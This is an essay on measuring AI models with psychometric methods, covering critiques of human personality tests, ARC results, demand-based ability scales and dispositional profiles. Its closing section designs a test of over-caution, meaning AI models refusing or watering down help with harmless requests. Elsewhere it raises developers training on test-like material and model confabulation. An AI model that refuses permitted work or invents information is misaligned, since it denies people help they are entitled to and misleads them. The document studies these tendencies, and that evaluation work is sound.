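Even if all three experiments favoured a state like anxiety, they would not show that the model felt anxious. Simon largely set feelings aside, even for people, and supposed that they come from the bodily arousal an interruption sets off. On that view, a system without a body would lack the usual source of feeling, but other theories don't require a body, and we can't use the questionnaire to decide which theory is right. When a person says "I feel tense", we take it as evidence because people usually say it only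 when it's true. But a language model has learned the sentence from people's writing, and post-training has shaped what it says about itself. Developers could train one model to deny all distress and score 20, and another to play a terrified character and score 80, but neither score would show what, if anything, the model felt.

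## Should machines have tests of their own?

To test a machine, researchers can adapt a human test, for example by rewriting an extraversion item about parties to be about conversations with users. They can also keep psychology's methods, such as factor analysis and validity checks, but write new questions. Or they can start with no trait in mind, record how many different models behave, and look for patterns worth naming. A measure that starts from machine behaviour is most likely to suit machines, but its scores are harder to compare with people's and to explain to users.

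### The argument against human tests

Tom Sühr, who led one of the early critiques of personality questionnaires for language models, has since argued against evaluating AI with human tests. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot had died.

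Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Psychologists write items for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample. They then estimate how strongly each item reflects the trait, replace the weak items and check the result on fresh data. This process supports using the scores to predict behaviour within that population, which doesn't include language models. The trait itself may not apply to models either, since the Big Five summarise regularities among beings with bodies and social lives.

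Sühr and colleagues also complain that many studies don't seriously test whether machines have personalities. In one reference sample, people's average Big Five scores lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives every item the same answer also scores near the midpoint on a balanced questionnaire, so its scores look human. If another model scores far from the human average, the researcher can say it has a different personality. A study that accepts either result as evidence of personality can't show that a model has none.

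Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on openness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of variance that the trait explains, 36 per cent in people and about 6 per cent in GPT-4. But the 100 runs differed only by chance, and 18 of the 60 items got the same answer every time. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is debatable.

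Tests written for AI can have similar faults. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average counts law nearly six times as heavily. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's score, but that would not mean its general intelligence had risen. Writing new questions for AI is therefore not enough. Contreras wrote his questionnaire for chatbots, and its scores still mostly failed to predict the chatbots' behaviour.

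### What human tests are still good for

A shared test is the obvious choice for comparing a machine with people. A hospital that wants a model to identify urgent patients needs to know how often its nurses and the model make mistakes on the same cases. It can make this comparison without claiming that the nurses and the model share an underlying trait. Google DeepMind's framework uses shared tests in this way, and even Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative about a model's capabilities.

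Another advantage of human constructs is that users understand them. "Careful with figures" means more to an accountant than "high on factor 3". But users may also expect a model described in familiar words to behave like a person described that way. Sühr and colleagues argue that testing models on the bar exam encourages misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing AI-generated fake cases. There is no evidence that an exam score misled these lawyers, but the risk is real, because a person who passes the bar exam usually knows not to invent a precedent, while a model can pass and still invent one.

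### From tasks to constructs

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose using psychology's methods without assuming that its traits apply to AI. They recommend moving from task-oriented evaluation, which tests a system on the tasks it will perform, to construct-oriented evaluation, which measures the properties behind its performance on many tasks. Task-oriented evaluation suits a program that only drives cars. But nobody can list in advance everything patients and doctors might ask of a general medical assistant, so evaluators would measure constructs such as communication and clinical reasoning.

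Evaluators first identify a construct, either from theory and expert opinion or from patterns in data. They then write items that measure it, and finally check that the scores are reliable and predict something that matters, such as user satisfaction. A construct used for people may need changing for machines. Wang and colleagues would remove awareness of one's own emotions from the definition of emotional intelligence in AI. They would also not count processing speed as a sign of intelligence, because small models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Confabulation, the invention of false information without intent to deceive, deserves far more attention in a test for machines than in one for people, because it is common in language models but rare in people outside certain neurological conditions.

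They go too far in claiming that we could confidently predict how well a medical assistant would perform without testing it on specific tasks. Their evidence that constructs predict outcomes such as school grades and job satisfaction is about people. The third stage has to establish whether a construct predicts anything in machines.

Another difficulty is that human scores are relative to a population, and machines have no natural population. Copying one program a thousand times can change the average score even if every program stays the same. In 2014, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed "universal psychometrics", which would extend psychological measurement to any intelligent system, including animals and AI. A test for a child, a crow and a robot can't rely on written instructions or on norms for one species. One way to give its scores a common meaning is to base them on the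 difficulty of the tasks.

### Chollet's tests of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) regards universal psychometrics as more promising than giving machines human IQ tests, which a program written for the purpose can pass. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, since developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so we can infer that a person who plays it well is intelligent, but a chess program may have acquired its skill differently.

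He would keep several principles of psychometrics. A test should measure broad abilities with many different tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before. It should also be reliable, valid, standardised and free from bias, which he thinks rules out tasks that depend on specifically human knowledge or reward a machine's fast reactions. He would not use the lists of human abilities as a template or test acquired abilities such as reading and writing. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues include both in their definition of AGI.

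Chollet built the first version of ARC on these principles. A test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, replaces the puzzles with interactive environments whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

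Models have improved on these tests very quickly. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the best model scored about half a per cent. The foundation later reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Astra's score was with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

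The scores show that a system can go from almost total failure to near-perfect performance within six months, but not why. Developers may have built models that learn better in unfamiliar situations, or trained models on environments similar to those in the test. Keeping the test environments secret doesn't rule out such training. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also means that the score measures the model and its software together.

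Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the original ARC, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, but its preview version scored only 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The new test is harder in several ways, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier score came from practice. But it does show that a near-perfect score on one test of learning is a poor predictor of the score on the next.

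### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea of basing scores on task demands into practice. It uses 18 rubrics to rate a question's demands from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five concern knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might rate 4 for modelling other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

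GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with a consensus of five human raters. To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3.

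This number is more stable than ordinary accuracy. Llama answered 62 per cent of the natural science questions correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change its ability either, so the scale doesn't require a population of machines.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of a prediction in which a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. With labels added, it looks like this:

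| Ability | Model's level | Task's demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 | not needed |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Natural science | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Modelling other minds | 2 | 0 | not needed |

The model should fail because its logical reasoning is too weak, however much science it knows. To turn this into a probability, suppose that the worst difference decides the outcome and that success follows the curve

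P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 × difference))

The chance of success is then about 5 per cent. It would rise to 50 per cent if the model's logical reasoning improved to level 4, or to 82 per cent if someone simplified the task so that it demanded only level 1.

For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these statistical models with two predictors that work from the question's text. The figures below are averages that give stronger language models more weight. They show the probability that a predictor rates a question the language model got right above one it got wrong, so random guessing gives 0.5.

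| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Llama model trained to predict success | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words) | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings had their clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on the measure in the table, which was for new questions from familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct. That percentage would be hard to interpret. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success for it would be right just as often.

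Predictions for o1 scored 0.853 on familiar tasks but only 0.710 on new benchmarks, and those for other reasoning models also got much worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions. That shortage matters more now because, as the researchers acknowledge in a later essay written as the ADeLe Team, much more powerful models have come out since the first version. The scales have no upper limit, but the questions only reach a certain difficulty. The researchers propose a further rubric for levels 5 to 10.

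Good predictions also don't show that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities. The researchers found that six of them predicted almost as well as all 18, and the ADeLe Team say the initial choice of list matters little as long as someone tests its predictions. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) trace the cognitive scales to research on people, animals and AI, and accept that every such list reflects a culture. The scales are therefore a compromise that uses words people understand but leaves out human constructs such as working memory and processing speed, which the researchers consider uninformative about AI.

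The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 existing benchmarks claim to measure with those they do measure. The overlap was highest for SciBench, at 40 per cent, and was zero for nine benchmarks. The standard is strict. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it covers a wide range of difficulty, so a logic test with only moderately hard questions can fail. *Scales++ (2025)* uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which makes evaluation cheaper.

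### Measuring dispositions

General scales measure what a model can do, but users also care about what it tends to do, such as whether it gives in to pressure or invents sources. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose a "Machine Mindprint", a profile of such tendencies that includes calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), resistance to suggestion, stability across contexts, and honesty about sources. They want to measure these tendencies without assuming or ruling out that a machine has a mind.

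A model can include "I may be wrong" in every answer and still be badly calibrated, so they recommend varying the situation and observing what changes. An evaluator might ask the same question as a neutral user, as a confident but mistaken one and as an upset one. Their "Trust Protocol" would combine such probes with reliability and validity checks and repeated monitoring, and use the results to decide where a model may be used.

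The two frameworks are at very different stages. Zhou and colleagues have measured 15 models and tested predictions on unseen tasks, though only for abilities and only with text. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin offer a philosophical argument, a list of dimensions and a protocol, and their outline of the paper includes no chapter of results from real models. Borrowing well-established statistical methods from psychology doesn't validate their profile. The list of dimensions also needs work. "Drift monitoring", for example, is something evaluators do rather than a tendency a model has.

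### Building a measure of over-caution

A developer who wants to measure over-caution, the tendency to refuse or water down help with harmless requests, has to define it first. The definition should exclude similar behaviour with other causes. A model that fails to help because it can't read a file is not over-cautious, nor is one that asks a patient's age before discussing a dose. The definition also has to state who decides what is harmless, such as a panel of doctors for medical requests.

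The test then needs both harmless and harmful requests, in similar words. It could ask, for example, how to kill a frozen computer process and how to kill a neighbour's dog. If all the requests were harmless, a model that helped with everything would get a perfect score. An equal mix serves the same purpose as what Meyer and colleagues call response orthogonality, because a model that always refuses would be right on only half the items.

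Signal detection theory, one of the methods that Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend, separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

readiness to refuse = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

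| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity | Readiness to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 20% | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Both models refuse a fifth of the harmless requests, but only model A is too ready to refuse. Model B leans towards helping and often misclassifies dangerous and harmless requests, so lowering its readiness to refuse would be a mistake. A readiness of zero, which favours neither refusing nor helping, isn't automatically ideal, because a developer may reasonably accept more needless refusals about explosives than about recipes.

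The evaluators should collect the model's responses to requests rather than ask it how cautious it is. They need to make many requests on different subjects, try each one in several fresh conversations, and include some longer exchanges in which the user explains an innocent purpose.

People who don't know which model wrote a response should then judge whether it withheld help. Raw agreement can make these raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each label 10 of 100 responses as over-cautious and agree on 88. By chance, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82 per cent, so they achieved only (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or a third, of the possible agreement beyond chance. They need clearer instructions before anyone uses their ratings or an AI judge trained to match them.

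Machines also allow a test of validity that psychologists can rarely run on people. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition of validity that requires the attribute to exist and changes in it to cause changes in the test score. Researchers could train copies of one model to be more or less cautious, using examples unlike the test items. They could then check whether the copies' readiness to refuse changes to match while their mathematical skill stays the same.

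The evaluators may have tailored the items to the models they had, so they should try the finished test on models from developers whose systems weren't used to choose the items. The scores should also predict something outside the test, such as how often people in a trial give up on a harmless task because the model won't help.

Each update requires a new measurement. Suppose a model refused 10 per cent of 200 harmless requests before an update and 14 per cent of another 200 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is

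√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 0.032

so the rise of 4 percentage points could easily be chance. With 2,000 requests each time, the standard error would be 0.010, and the same rise would be hard to dismiss. The evaluators should also write some new requests for every round and keep them private, so that developers can't train a model on them.
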